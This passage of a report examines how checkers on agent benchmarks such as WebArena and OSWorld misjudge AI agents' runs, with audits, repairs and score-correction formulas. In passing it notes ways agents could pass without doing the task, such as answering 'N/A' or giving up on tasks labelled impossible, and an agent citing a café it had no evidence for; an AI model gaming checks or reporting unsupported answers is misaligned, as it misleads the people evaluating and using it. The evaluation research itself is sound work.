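If $C$ is empty, nobody can complete the task, and the task is broken. A failed run on a broken task is no evidence against the agent, but it isn't a false fail either, because the user still didn't get what they asked for. (WebArena's 36 deliberately impossible tasks aren't broken in this sense, since an agent can complete them by answering "N/A".)

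### Right answers in the wrong format

*AgentOccam* (2024), a paper on a web agent of the same name, lists the WebArena checkers that its researchers corrected. For a task that asks for a hospital's phone number, the `exact_match` check accepted "4125785000" but not "The phone number is 4125785000". Another check accepted "778m" but not "778 m". For a task to announce a meeting on the forum, the checker looked for "Dec 15th" and rejected "December 15th".

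Some reference answers contain grammatical errors, which a language model tends to correct as it writes. One forum task required the words "is car necessary in NYC", so a post that said "is a car necessary in NYC" would fail.

An LLM judge avoids most of these problems but can have others. For five map tasks, `fuzzy_match` compared the whole answer with each half of the reference separately, for example with "driving: 2min" and then with "walking: 16min". An answer that gave both times contained more than either half, so the judge would call it partially correct, which scores zero. An agent could find both times, but the checkers would have rejected any answer, including the reference answer itself.

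Miyai and colleagues checked 72 `fuzzy_match` verdicts on their own benchmark by hand and disagreed with two. In both, the agent had used a product's common short name and the reference answer used the official name.

### Valid solutions the author didn't expect

Many web pages have more than one address. In one WebArena task, the agent had to open the shop's headphones section, and the checker accepted only the address ending in `/electronics/headphones.html`. The shop shows the same content at `/electronics.html?cat=60`, so an agent that ended there was marked as failed.

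Desktop software offers even more ways to complete a task. One task in OSWorld asks the agent to switch Chrome's interface to Korean. *Surfer 2* (2025), a paper on a computer-use agent, explains that the benchmark's annotators had labelled this task impossible because they saw no language selector, so an agent that gave up would presumably have passed. The paper's agent instead opened a terminal, changed the language with system commands and restarted Chrome in Korean.

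*Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (XLANG Lab, 2025) describes similar cases. When a user asks for double spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document, an agent can select them one at a time or both at once. The second method also changes the blank line between them, so a checker with only one reference document rejects one of the two results. The OSWorld team had spent over 400 hours on four rounds of checks before the first release, and still received about 300 reports of problems.

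### Wrong and outdated references

WebArena-Lite comes from *VisualAgentBench* (2024), whose researchers chose 165 WebArena tasks and corrected 39 of them. These are some of the references they changed:

| Task | Original reference | Corrected reference |
|---|---|---|
| Name the customer with the fifth most completed orders | Jane Doe | Matt Baker |
| Give the driving time from Pittsburgh to Philadelphia | 5h 47m | 8h 33m |
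| Count two people's commits to a project on one day | 1 | 0 |
| Submit a merge request with Roshan Jossy as reviewer | Justin Armstrong | Roshan Jossy |

In the last task, an agent that followed the instruction failed and one that chose the wrong reviewer could pass, so a wrong reference can cause both kinds of error. These mistakes remained even though two people had annotated each of WebArena's information-seeking questions.

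Other references depend on where or when somebody runs the benchmark. The answer to one task is a command for copying a software project. The original reference included the address of a server at Carnegie Mellon University, but the correct command has a different address on anyone else's copy of the site. *Surfer 2* also changed a reference from 24 orders to 21.

The answer that looks right can depend on what the agent observes. In a task from Miyai and colleagues, a product rating looks like four stars out of five in a screenshot, or 80 out of 100, but the accessibility tree gives it as 78, which is the reference answer. An agent that used only screenshots would fail for reporting what a human visitor sees, so the researchers supply the tree for such tasks.

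### Ambiguous instructions

Several WebArena tasks ask the agent to "draft" an email to the shop's owner through the contact form. The checker reads the form and passes the run only if the message is filled in and unsent. *AgentOccam* reports that every capable agent tested sent the message unless the prompt told it not to. Sending the message empties the form, so the run fails.

Whether this is a false fail depends on what "draft" means to the user. Someone who wanted to read the email first would also count the run as failed. Other WebArena tasks of this kind add "Don't submit yet", which removes the ambiguity. *AgentOccam* aimed to change only clear errors, so it left the original check in place.

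In an OSWorld task, a user asks for a new column in a table that already has columns A and B. One agent put it in column D, but the checker looked only in column C. Most people would probably expect the new column to be next to the others, but the instruction didn't require it. In cases like these, reviewers have to agree on which outcomes count as correct before they can judge whether the checker made a mistake, and they may disagree.

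### A completed task and an invalid stop

In the run from Gan and colleagues described earlier, GPT-5.5 had to find how long it takes to drive from Joe Biden's hometown to Bridgeport. It found the answer, about three hours and 24 minutes, but then wrote its final action in an invalid format. When it finally produced a correct exit, the system still recorded an execution error.

Here the model solved the problem but failed because of how it returned the result. But reviewers can't excuse every invalid stop, because an agent that finds a travel time and never reports it leaves the user without an answer. Gan and colleagues accept that a run can be wrongly marked as failed when a valid result is followed by an incompatible stop. Even so, they upheld nine failures in their best set-up where the main cause was an invalid action.

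### Broken tasks

In a run on AssistantBench, which uses the live web, an agent had to find a place to eat. DuckDuckGo returned an error, and Google then showed a CAPTCHA. An OSWorld task asks about the computer's battery percentage, but the virtual machine has no battery data.

Self-hosted websites can break too. Miyai and colleagues report that since April 2025, searches for places on WebArena's map site have returned no results, and they left all 128 map tasks out of their review of the benchmark. The *Surfer 2* researchers got their copy of the map working by hand, so whether a task is possible can depend on which team's servers it runs on.

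A change to a live website can make a task impossible or cause a checker to fail a correct run. XLANG Lab found that speedtest.net had removed the option to export results as a file, so no agent could complete a task that required it. When Apple changed the addresses of its product comparison pages, users could still compare two phones, but a checker that tested for the old address would reject the right page. In a review of the OSWorld benchmark, Epoch AI estimates that 10% of the tasks depend on live web data.

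### How many WebArena tasks have faults

Miyai and colleagues ran three agents, built on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the 684 WebArena tasks that don't use the map. All three failed the same 229. The researchers reviewed these and found faults in 134, of which 75 had annotation errors, including ambiguous instructions, and 59 had unsuitable checks. They concluded that scores would level off at around 80%.

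This isn't a strict limit. An agent can pass a task with an ambiguous instruction if it happens to read the instruction as the task's author did. The researchers also didn't review the tasks that at least one agent had passed, and some of those may have faults too. Still, the estimate may help explain a result in the introduction, where Claude Opus 4.6 failed about a quarter of WebArena's tasks in all five attempts. The 134 tasks are 16.5% of the full benchmark. If Anthropic's version still had these faults and the agent failed all 134 tasks in every attempt, they would account for well over half of those repeated failures.

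Other counts differ because they include different kinds of corrections. *Surfer 2* corrected 71 of the 812 tasks, or 8.7%, but separately replaced strict string comparisons with LLM judges. The 39 corrections in WebArena-Lite cover 23.6% of its tasks, and more than half of those corrections changed only the type of comparison. For example, the task whose answer is "Samantha Jones" now accepts a full sentence that contains her name.

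Measuring false fails requires examining the runs, because not every failure on a faulty task is a false fail. An agent can fail a task with a wrong reference answer because it never found the right page.

### An audit of 150 failed runs

In July 2026, Dong and colleagues reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Of these, 93 were web runs from AgentRewardBench's collection, and 57 came from three agents on OSWorld-Verified, the repaired edition of OSWorld. The researchers sampled evenly across agents and, for OSWorld, also across application types.

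Two language models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, first independently labelled each run as a genuine failure, a false fail, a broken task or unclear. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of the runs without seeing the models' verdicts or each other's. These were the 74 runs on which the models disagreed about the verdict or the cause of failure, and 30 on which they agreed. For the remaining 46, the researchers kept the label the two models had agreed on.

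| Benchmark | Runs | Genuine failures | False fails | Broken tasks | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 23 | 18 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 18 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 16 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| OSWorld-Verified (desktop) | 57 | 47 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| All | 150 | 122 | 16 | 7 | 5 |

Overall, 10.7% of the runs were false fails (95% confidence interval 6.7–16.6%) and 4.7% were on broken tasks (2.3–9.3%).

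The causes differ by benchmark. On WebArena, all five false fails occurred because string matching rejected a correct answer. In one, the agent had correctly listed the five posts, out of the top ten on the books forum, that recommended a single book. On OSWorld-Verified, the checkers did not accept eight valid alternative solutions. All the broken web tasks were on AssistantBench, the only one of the four web benchmarks that uses live sites.

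WorkArena had no false fails, which fits its exact instructions and its checks on saved records. But with only 24 runs, its true false-fail rate could still be as high as 14%. WebArena had five false fails in 23 runs, and the interval for its rate is about 10% to 42%. The difference is probably real, because if the five false fails had been spread at random across all 47 runs, all five would have been on WebArena only about 2% of the time.

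A larger sample supports the WebArena figure. The AgentRewardBench counts given earlier imply that WebArena's rules marked 229 runs as failed, and human experts considered 55 of those (24%) successful. Dong and colleagues' figure was 5 of 23 (22%). Both samples come from the same collection, so they aren't independent evidence about other agents, but different people labelled them.

### What reviewers can see and agree on

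Dong and colleagues also had the two models repeat the review without screenshots. GPT-5.5 then found 8 false fails instead of 14, and Claude found 6 instead of 10. In all, removing the screenshots changed 12 of GPT-5.5's verdicts and 13 of Claude's. Without images, a model often had no evidence that an agent had completed the task, so it was more likely to accept the recorded failure. An audit based only on text logs will therefore probably find too few false fails.

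Human reviewers also disagreed. Of the 104 runs that everyone labelled, one group of people classed 20.2% as false fails or broken tasks, and the other group classed 13.5% that way. The figure was also 13.5% for GPT-5.5, and 7.7% for Claude. These runs were harder to judge than average, because they included every run on which the models had disagreed. Still, the choice of reviewer could change the result by as much as the sampling error, and the published confidence intervals cover only the sampling error.

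### All of WebArena-Lite under four settings

Gan and colleagues' audit, published in October 2026, covers all 165 tasks in WebArena-Lite. GPT-5.5 attempted each task in four settings, with a limit of 15 or 25 actions and with or without written guidance on how to carry out the task. People then reviewed every run that the checker had marked as failed.

They changed a verdict to a success if the record showed the requested result and the checker had rejected it for one of these reasons:

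- The answer was equivalent to the reference but in a different format.
- The answer contained harmless extra text.
- The items were in a different order, and the user hadn't asked for a particular one.
- The agent had changed the website correctly, but the final string comparison missed the change.

The reviewers didn't accept an unfinished form, an answer with no support on any page, or a claim in the agent's memory that conflicted with the website. They gave the most weight to the website's state, then to screenshots, the results of the agent's actions, its final answer, and its memory. A second reviewer looked at ambiguous cases.

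| Setting | Passed by the checker | Successful after review | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 actions, no guidance | 49 (29.7%) | 58 (35.2%) | 9 (5.45 points) |
| 15 actions, with guidance | 49 (29.7%) | 61 (37.0%) | 12 (7.27 points) |
| 25 actions, no guidance | 43 (26.1%) | 57 (34.5%) | 14 (8.49 points) |
| 25 actions, with guidance | 51 (30.9%) | 63 (38.2%) | 12 (7.27 points) |

The review found that 47 of the 468 runs marked as failures (10.0%) had succeeded, even though WebArena-Lite had already repaired many of WebArena's checkers. Those repairs probably explain why the rate is about half what Dong and colleagues found on WebArena. The 47 runs probably cover fewer than 47 tasks, since one faulty checker can reject a correct run in all four settings.

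The errors also affected comparisons between settings. By the checker's count, the agent without guidance had six fewer successes with a limit of 25 actions than with a limit of 15. After the review, the difference was one. At 15 actions, guidance made no difference to the checker's count, but the review found three more successes with guidance than without. The corrected gains from guidance are not statistically significant at either limit. The agent attempted each task only once per setting, so another set of runs could easily change these differences by a few tasks.

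The rule about harmless extra text requires reviewers to judge what counts as harmless. It allows "The phone number is 4125785000", but a generous reviewer might also accept an answer that names the right customer and two wrong ones. Gan and colleagues do not report how often their reviewers agreed. Because the reviewers saw only failed runs, leniency could only raise the score. A fairer test would give reviewers both passed and failed runs without showing them the checker's verdicts.

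### An audit of desktop tasks

One audit examined both passes and failures, though on desktop rather than web tasks. In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) reviewed runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 361 tasks from OSWorld-Verified. The benchmark's checkers had passed 55.9% of the runs, or about 202. The researchers examined all of these by hand and found no false passes. With a sample of that size, a false-pass rate much above 2% would be unlikely, provided the reviewers didn't miss any.

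Two annotators then reviewed the failures. One found 37 false fails and the other 35, and they agreed on 34. Where they disagreed, the researchers kept the checker's verdict. The 34 agreed cases are about 21% of the failures, and counting them as successes raises the agent's success rate by 9.4 percentage points, to about 65%.

The Korean-language task was among them. In another, the agent had to identify a mountain in a photograph and rename the file after it. It chose "Mount Huashan.jpg", but the checker accepted only listed variants such as "Mount Hua.jpg" and "Huashan Mountain.jpg".

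Cui and colleagues had some incentive to find false fails because they were testing their own LLM-based verifier, and each run it passed that the benchmark had failed counted against it. The verifier's precision was 79.2% measured against the original checkers and 94.0% against the human labels. The two annotators agreed closely, which is reassuring, but both were researchers in the same field and may have shared the same idea of what counts as completing a task.

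### False fails among stronger agents

Gan and colleagues' agent scores well below the best on WebArena. Its highest score was 38.2% even after the review, while *Surfer 2* reports 67.4% on the full benchmark before its manual corrections. The two use different sets of tasks and check answers differently. Many of the GPT-5.5 runs ended in scrolling loops, so there were few correct results for the checker to reject.

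A stronger agent would give it more. In the notation of the earlier sections, where $p$ is the true success rate, $R$ the checker's recall and $F$ the share of failed runs it passes,

$$\text{share of fails that are false} = \frac{p(1-R)}{p(1-R) + (1-p)(1-F)}.$$

In Gan and colleagues' best setting, the checker passed 51 of 63 successful runs, so its recall $R$ was about 81% if none of its passes were false. With the same recall and no false passes, an agent that truly succeeded on 70% of tasks would score about 57%. Of its runs marked as failed, 31% would actually be successes, compared with 10.5% in Gan and colleagues' setting.

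Recall may change, however. A stronger agent may follow format instructions more closely and make fewer invalid stops, which would reduce false fails. But it may also increase false fails by finding more solutions that the task's author never considered, as the agent that switched Chrome to Korean did.

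## Repairing checkers and correcting scores

When an audit finds faulty checkers, researchers can repair them, or keep them and calculate how much the errors change the score. Most have tried repair. Akkil and colleagues revised WebVoyager's tasks, Wang and colleagues stopped agents from reaching WebArena's reference answers, and WebArena-Lite's developers corrected 39 of its 165 tasks. The most extensive repair is ServiceNow's WebArena-Verified, released in December 2025, which covers all 812 WebArena tasks.

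### What ServiceNow changed

ServiceNow kept WebArena's websites but reviewed every task's instruction, reference answer and checker. According to its *Welcome to WebArena-Verified*, the new checkers use neither substring matching nor an LLM judge. The agent returns its answer as JSON, a standard format for structured data. One field gives the type of task it performed (retrieving information, changing something or navigating to a page). Other fields give a status, such as success or a particular error, and any data the user asked for. The harness also has to save the browser's network traffic.

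ServiceNow's *v1.0.0*, a page about the first version of the new format, explains how these records replace WebArena's three functions:

| WebArena's check | What WebArena-Verified checks instead |
|---|---|
| `string_match`: the agent's answer | The data, status and task type in the structured answer |
| `url_match`: the address of the final page | The browser's request for that page, and whether the agent reported a navigation task |
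| `program_html`: content on the website | The request the browser sent to make the change |

### The airports near Niagara Falls

One WebArena task asks for the full address of every US international airport within a 60 km drive of Niagara Falls. An agent on WebArena's leaderboard replied that there was one, Buffalo-Niagara International Airport, and gave an address that included the street, town, county, state and country.

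The original instruction doesn't define a full address. Another agent might leave out the county or write "NY" instead of "New York". A `must_include` check for the complete address would reject both versions, while an LLM judge might accept either.

In WebArena-Verified, the instruction asks for each airport's name, state and ZIP code in separate fields. ServiceNow gives an example answer with two entries:

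| Name | State | ZIP code |
|---|---|---|
| Niagara Falls International Airport | New York | 14304 |
| Buffalo-Niagara International Airport | New York | 14225 |

The leaderboard agent's answer would fail the new check even in the right format because it leaves out Niagara Falls International Airport. Under the old rules, a developer would have had to work out whether the missing airport or the wording of the address caused the failure.

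The repair also changed the task slightly. The street isn't one of the required fields, so an agent can now pass without finding it.

In another task, the agent must report how many successful orders a shop had in each month from January to May 2023. The correct counts are 12, 7, 5, 9 and 5. ServiceNow shows a sample answer that mixes "Jan" and "Feb" with "March" and "April". The checker converts these to full month names before comparing them with the reference, and it also standardizes dates, currencies, addresses and coordinates. It also checks that each count is paired with the right month, which a `must_include` check for the five numbers wouldn't do.

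This method needs answers that a program can compare. ServiceNow's *Removing LLM-Based Evaluation* describes two ways to get them: stating the required format in the instruction, and rewording the instruction to ask for verifiable data. Both make the benchmark more reliable but less like ordinary use, since few people tell an assistant which field should contain the ZIP code.

### Task types and error codes

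The task type and status are meant to prevent some false passes. Suppose a user asks for information, and the agent opens the right page but never reports the answer. If the original checker looked only at the page's address, the run would pass. WebArena-Verified fails it because the agent didn't return the data.

The opposite case, a false pass, is less clear. ServiceNow describes a task that only requires the agent to open a page, but the agent thinks it must also find a value there. It opens the right page and doesn't find the value. ServiceNow considers a pass incorrect because the agent misunderstood the task. But the page the user wanted is open, so the run succeeded by Zhou and colleagues' standard of functional correctness. Marking the run as a failure may therefore produce what others would regard as a false fail.

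A similar problem arises when an agent runs out of steps while it happens to be on the right page. The original checker would pass the run. The new rules also require the agent to report success, so the verdict depends partly on whether the agent recognised that it had finished.

For impossible tasks, ServiceNow's *Handling of Unachievable Tasks* replaces "N/A" with specific codes, such as `NOT_FOUND_ERROR` and `PERMISSION_DENIED_ERROR`. An empty reply no longer passes, and an agent that gives up on every task has to guess the right code each time. But the codes can overlap. An agent asked to edit a stranger's post could reasonably report either that it lacks permission or that the site doesn't allow the action, and a checker that accepts only one answer would fail some correct refusals.

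### Checks on network traffic

According to ServiceNow's *Network Event-Based Evaluation*, a check on the saved traffic can specify the address the browser requested, the data it sent, the page the request came from and the server's response code. It can ignore details that change from run to run, such as a session number.

One example in the documentation checks whether the browser requested a sales report for 1 to 28 February 2023. A check like this would catch the unfinished February report in the study by Gan and colleagues, because the browser never requested it.

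These checks infer the website's stored state from the browser's request and the server's reply, although ServiceNow describes them as verifying that state. For example, to check for a new forum post, the checker may look for the submitted form and the reply code 302, which redirects the browser to another page. Many sites redirect after accepting a form and show the form again after rejecting it, so the code is good evidence that the site stored the post. But if the agent publishes the post and then deletes it, the original request remains in the record, and a check that accepts any matching request would still pass.

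ServiceNow also lists several things that can't be verified from the traffic, including whether particular text appears on the page, how the page looks, and information held only by the page's scripts.

Researchers can score a run offline only if the harness saved its network traffic and the agent gave a structured answer. Most WebArena runs from before the repair have neither, so their scores can't easily be converted into WebArena-Verified scores. Each WebArena-Verified result includes the software version and two checksums, codes that change if anyone alters the checkers or the tasks, so two teams can confirm that they used the same rules.

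### How much the repair helped

ServiceNow reports that the new checkers reduced false fails by about 11% for the one baseline agent it evaluated. This could mean a relative reduction or a drop of 11 percentage points. In Gan and colleagues' best set-up, for example, the checker wrongly failed 12 runs, or 10.5% of all the runs it failed. A relative reduction of 11% would correct about one of these verdicts, while a drop of 11 points in the share of fail verdicts that were wrong would correct all 12. ServiceNow's summary of the results has no figure for false passes.

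ServiceNow also changed how it reports scores. WebArena's 812 tasks come from only 241 templates, and tasks from the same template often share a checker, so one mistake can affect several of them. ServiceNow therefore calculates a success rate for each template and averages those rates:

$$\text{template average} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\frac{\text{passes on template } j}{\text{tasks from template } j}$$

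where $T$ is the number of templates. If an agent passes all five tasks from one template and fails the only task from another, its ordinary success rate is 83%, but its template average is 50%. A faulty template then counts only once, however many tasks researchers made from it.

For researchers who can't run all 812 tasks, ServiceNow provides a smaller set called WebArena-Verified Hard. The paper's abstract says this set has 137 tasks and cuts the cost of evaluation by 83%, which is also the reduction in the number of tasks. However, ServiceNow's documentation and released package both list 258 tasks, about 32% of the benchmark. If cost depends only on the number of tasks, the current subset saves about 68%. A score on the hard subset is ambiguous unless it comes with the number of tasks or the software version.

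### Agents that take a different route

A network check works well when an agent clicks through a website as a person would, but it can fail an agent that gets the same result another way. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu et al., 2026) describes this problem with Baya, an agent that writes a program for the whole task before it sees any content from the website, so that malicious text on a page can't change its plan. The program calls prepared functions, many of which contact the website's server directly.

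Baya can publish a forum post without the benchmark's browser submitting the form. A checker that requires the form's network request will then fail the run even though the post is on the forum, so Chow and colleagues didn't use the network checks for Baya.

Browser agents could have a similar problem. In one of ServiceNow's examples, the check requires the browser to reach a product page from a search page. An agent that entered the product's address directly would fail, even though it ended on the same page. This brings back some of the dependence on a particular route that Zhou and colleagues had tried to remove. However, the example only illustrates what the software can do, and a check on one request is far less restrictive than a recorded sequence of clicks.

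Chow and colleagues kept ServiceNow's revised instructions but went back to WebArena's checks on answers and website content, correcting the references by hand where necessary. Because they couldn't check the final address for Baya, they changed each navigation task to require the agent to report something that appeared only on the destination page. A correct answer shows that the agent reached the right information, but not that it left the page open for the user.

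Chow and colleagues also tested conventional agents that choose one action at a time. They gave these agents credit for passing either the new checks or, where suitable traffic existed, ServiceNow's checks. Even with this extra chance for the conventional agents, Baya averaged 77.8% over three models, compared with 66.7% for an agent that could use both the browser and the website's programming interfaces, and 55.1% for one that used only the browser. They don't report how many of Baya's successful runs the network checks would have failed.

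Some faulty tasks also seem to have survived the audit. Chow and colleagues looked at 623 single-website tasks and rejected 42 (6.7%) as ambiguous, underspecified or impossible to complete reliably. Their example is drafting a message without sending it, which was also disputed in earlier reviews of WebArena. Another team might have kept some of these tasks.

### Tasks that teams couldn't run

Even with a perfect checker, researchers need working copies of the websites. Kim and colleagues couldn't download the data for WebArena's copy of Wikipedia, so they left out 23 of the 812 tasks. Their best interface scored 67.9% on the remaining 789, or about 536 tasks. On all 812 tasks, the score would have been between 66.0%, if the agent had failed all 23 missing tasks, and 68.8%, if it had passed them all. The missing tasks make little difference to this result, but they could change the outcome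 of a close comparison.

The differences between studies are larger. Chow and colleagues also excluded tasks that involve several websites, which left 581. Their figures give GPT-5.6 Luna an overall score of 62.0% with a browser alone, while Kim and colleagues obtained 67.9% with the same model and their own interface. Both studies used WebArena-Verified, but their tasks, checks and harnesses differed, so we can't attribute the difference of about six points to the interface.

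### Five judges instead of fixed rules

*Surfer 2*, the October 2025 paper on H Company's agent, took nearly the opposite approach. It kept WebArena's checks on addresses and page content but replaced the string comparisons with five separate calls to GPT-4.1. An answer passes if at least three calls accept it. The paper also corrected errors in 71 tasks, including misspelled instructions, outdated links and wrong order counts.

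This change can make checks stricter on the 176 WebArena tasks that use `must_include`, where a judge can reject an answer that contains the right words among wrong ones, and more lenient on the 45 that use `exact_match`, where it can accept a correct answer in a full sentence. There seem to be more opportunities for stricter judgements, but the overall effect depends on how often agents gave each kind of answer.

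A majority vote can remove some random errors. If each of the five calls is wrong with probability $e$, independently of the others, then

$$P(\text{majority wrong}) = \sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}e^k(1-e)^{5-k}.$$

*Surfer 2* estimates that LLM-based evaluation has an error rate of 5–10%. If each of the five calls had a 10% error rate and their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong only 0.9% of the time. But all five calls use the same model and evaluate the same answer, so they will often make the same mistake. If GPT-4.1 misjudges a particular answer 60% of the time, the vote on that answer will be wrong 68% of the time. Voting makes the verdict more consistent, but not always more accurate.

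The larger difficulty is comparing the score with other agents' scores. Surfer 2 succeeded on 69.6% of WebArena's tasks with the corrected tasks and 67.4% without them, about 18 fewer tasks. The researchers present the lower figure as a more transparent comparison with earlier agents. It removes the effect of their manual corrections but still relies on their five judges, while other teams' published scores generally come from different checks. Surfer 2 may well have been better than earlier agents, but to separate its ability from the effect of the judges, the researchers would have to apply the original checks to its runs or the five judges to the earlier agents' runs.

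When two teams use the same version of ServiceNow's fixed rules, the same files always produce the same verdict. LLM judges can accept a correct answer that nobody anticipated, but the underlying model may change or become unavailable.

### Calculating the true success rate

Researchers can't always rerun an agent with a repaired checker, since the model may no longer be available. If they know how often the original checker was wrong, they can correct the score instead.

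The earlier formula for the score that an LLM judge reports works for any checker. Let $p$ again be the agent's true success rate, $m$ (earlier $1 - R$) the share of successful runs that the checker fails, and $f$ (earlier $F$) the share of unsuccessful runs that it passes. The reported score $r$ is then

$$r = p(1-m) + (1-p)f.$$

Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{r-f}{1-m-f}.$$

The formula needs $m + f$ to be less than 1, which means that the checker passes successful runs more often than unsuccessful ones.

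In the best set-up of Gan and colleagues, the checker passed 51 of 165 runs, and the review raised the number of successes to 63. If none of the 51 passes was false, the checker missed 12 of 63 successful runs:

$$m = \frac{12}{63} = 19.0\%, \qquad p = \frac{0.309 - 0}{1 - 0.190 - 0} = 38.2\%.$$

The same 12 runs make up only 10.5% of the 114 that the checker failed, so 10.5% is the chance that a fail verdict in this set-up was wrong. In the formula, $m$ is the chance that a successful run received a fail verdict, which is 19.0%. Using 10.5% for $m$ by mistake would give a corrected score of 34.5%, nearly four points too low.

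A different formula can use the 10.5% directly. If $a$ is the share of passes that are false and $b$ the share of fails that are false, then

$$p = r(1-a) + (1-r)b.$$

This is convenient when reviewers can check only a sample of the runs. Suppose that an agent passes 60% of a benchmark's tasks. Reviewers examine 100 randomly chosen passes and 100 randomly chosen fails, and find that 4 of the passes and 20 of the fails are wrong. The corrected score is $0.6 \times 0.96 + 0.4 \times 0.20$, or 65.6%. The uncertainty from sampling the verdicts is about 4 points either way, even though the reviewers looked at only 200 runs. (These numbers are invented.)

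### If some of the passes are false

Gan and colleagues didn't review the passes, so their corrected score of 38.2% depends on the assumption that $f$ is zero. If the checker passed 5% of unsuccessful runs and still missed 19.0% of successful ones, the true success rate would be

$$p = \frac{0.309 - 0.05}{1 - 0.190 - 0.05} = 34.1\%.$$

One could also hold constant the 12 false fails that the reviewers found, instead of the percentage. The result is then slightly higher, because any false passes also reduce the number of successes of which those 12 are a share:

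| False-pass rate $f$ | True success rate if $m$ stays at 19.0% | True success rate with 12 false fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.2% | 38.2% |
| 2% | 36.6% | 36.9% |
| 5% | 34.1% | 34.9% |
| 9% | 30.4% | 32.1% |

The last row uses a false-pass rate of 9%, roughly what experts in AgentRewardBench found for WebArena's original rules. At that rate, most or all of the correction disappears, and the original score of 30.9% would be about right. The rate may be too high here, because WebArena-Lite has repaired some of those rules and GPT-5.5 is a much newer model. Checking the 51 passes would have measured the actual rate, with fewer than half as many reviews as the 114 failures required.

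### Error rates from another study

Using $m$ and $f$ from one audit to correct another team's score can give badly wrong results. In AgentRewardBench, WebArena's rules missed 55 of 119 successful runs, or 46.2%. With that error rate and no false passes, an agent that completed every task would score 53.8%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 68.0% on WebArena, so the rate can't apply to its runs. Anthropic had changed the judge, and newer models may also give answers in formats that the checkers accept more often.

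Using Gan and colleagues' rate of $m = 19.0\%$ and setting $f = 0$ raises Claude Opus 4.6's score to 84.0%. This result is possible but too uncertain to be useful. The rate comes from a small sample, 12 missed successes out of 63, and its 95% interval runs from about 11% to 30%. The corrected score could therefore be anywhere from 77% to 98%, even before considering false passes or the differences between the two agents.

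A checker's error rate can differ even when the model and tasks stay the same. In the four GPT-5.5 set-ups that Gan and colleagues reviewed, the checker missed between 15.5% and 24.6% of the successful runs.

### Comparisons between agents and settings

People often care more about whether one agent is better than another than about either agent's exact score. If the checker has the same error rates for both, the difference between their reported scores is

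$$r_2 - r_1 = (p_2 - p_1)(1-m-f).$$

The checker's errors make the difference between the two agents' scores look smaller but don't change which agent is ahead. If the checker misses 19.0% of each agent's successes and has no false passes, a true lead of 10 points will appear as 8.1 points on average.

Checker errors can distort a comparison when the error rates differ between settings. When Gan and colleagues raised the limit from 15 to 25 actions for the agent without guidance, the checker's count of successes fell from 49 to 43, but the corrected count fell only from 58 to 57. The checker marked 9 successes as failures at the lower limit and 14 at the higher one, which accounts for five of the six successes apparently lost. If it had missed the same share at both limits, it would have counted about 48 successes at 25 actions instead of 43.

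The checker distorted some of the other comparisons too:

| Change | Difference in the checker's count | Difference after review |
|---|---|---|
| Adding guidance, 15 actions | 0 | +3 |
| Adding guidance, 25 actions | +8 | +6 |
| Raising the limit, no guidance | −6 | −1 |
| Raising the limit, with guidance | +2 | +2 |

The checker's errors masked a small improvement in one case and exaggerated one in another. Chance alone could cause such distortions. The rise from 9 to 14 false fails could easily be due to chance, and a similar difference could appear in any comparison between two sets of runs. A correction based on an audit of one setting wouldn't remove chance errors from the other.

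Gan and colleagues caution that their results at limits of 15 and 25 actions are not directly comparable, and they give more weight to comparisons between runs with and without guidance at the same limit.

At 25 actions, the agent completed 20 tasks only with guidance and 14 others only without it, so the net gain of six hides changes in both directions. An exact test that pairs the results by task gives a p-value of 0.39, so a difference this large would be common even if guidance had no overall effect. The individual results are still useful for seeing where guidance helped. With guidance, for example, the agent found the route to the shop's best-seller report, but it also answered a question about the nearest café with a place it had no evidence for.

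Gan and colleagues recommend publishing the original score alongside the corrected one, with the rules for changing a verdict and the number of verdicts changed. A reader who disagrees with one of those rules, such as one that accepts answers with harmless extra text, can recalculate the score without it only if researchers also publish each task's verdict and the reason for it.
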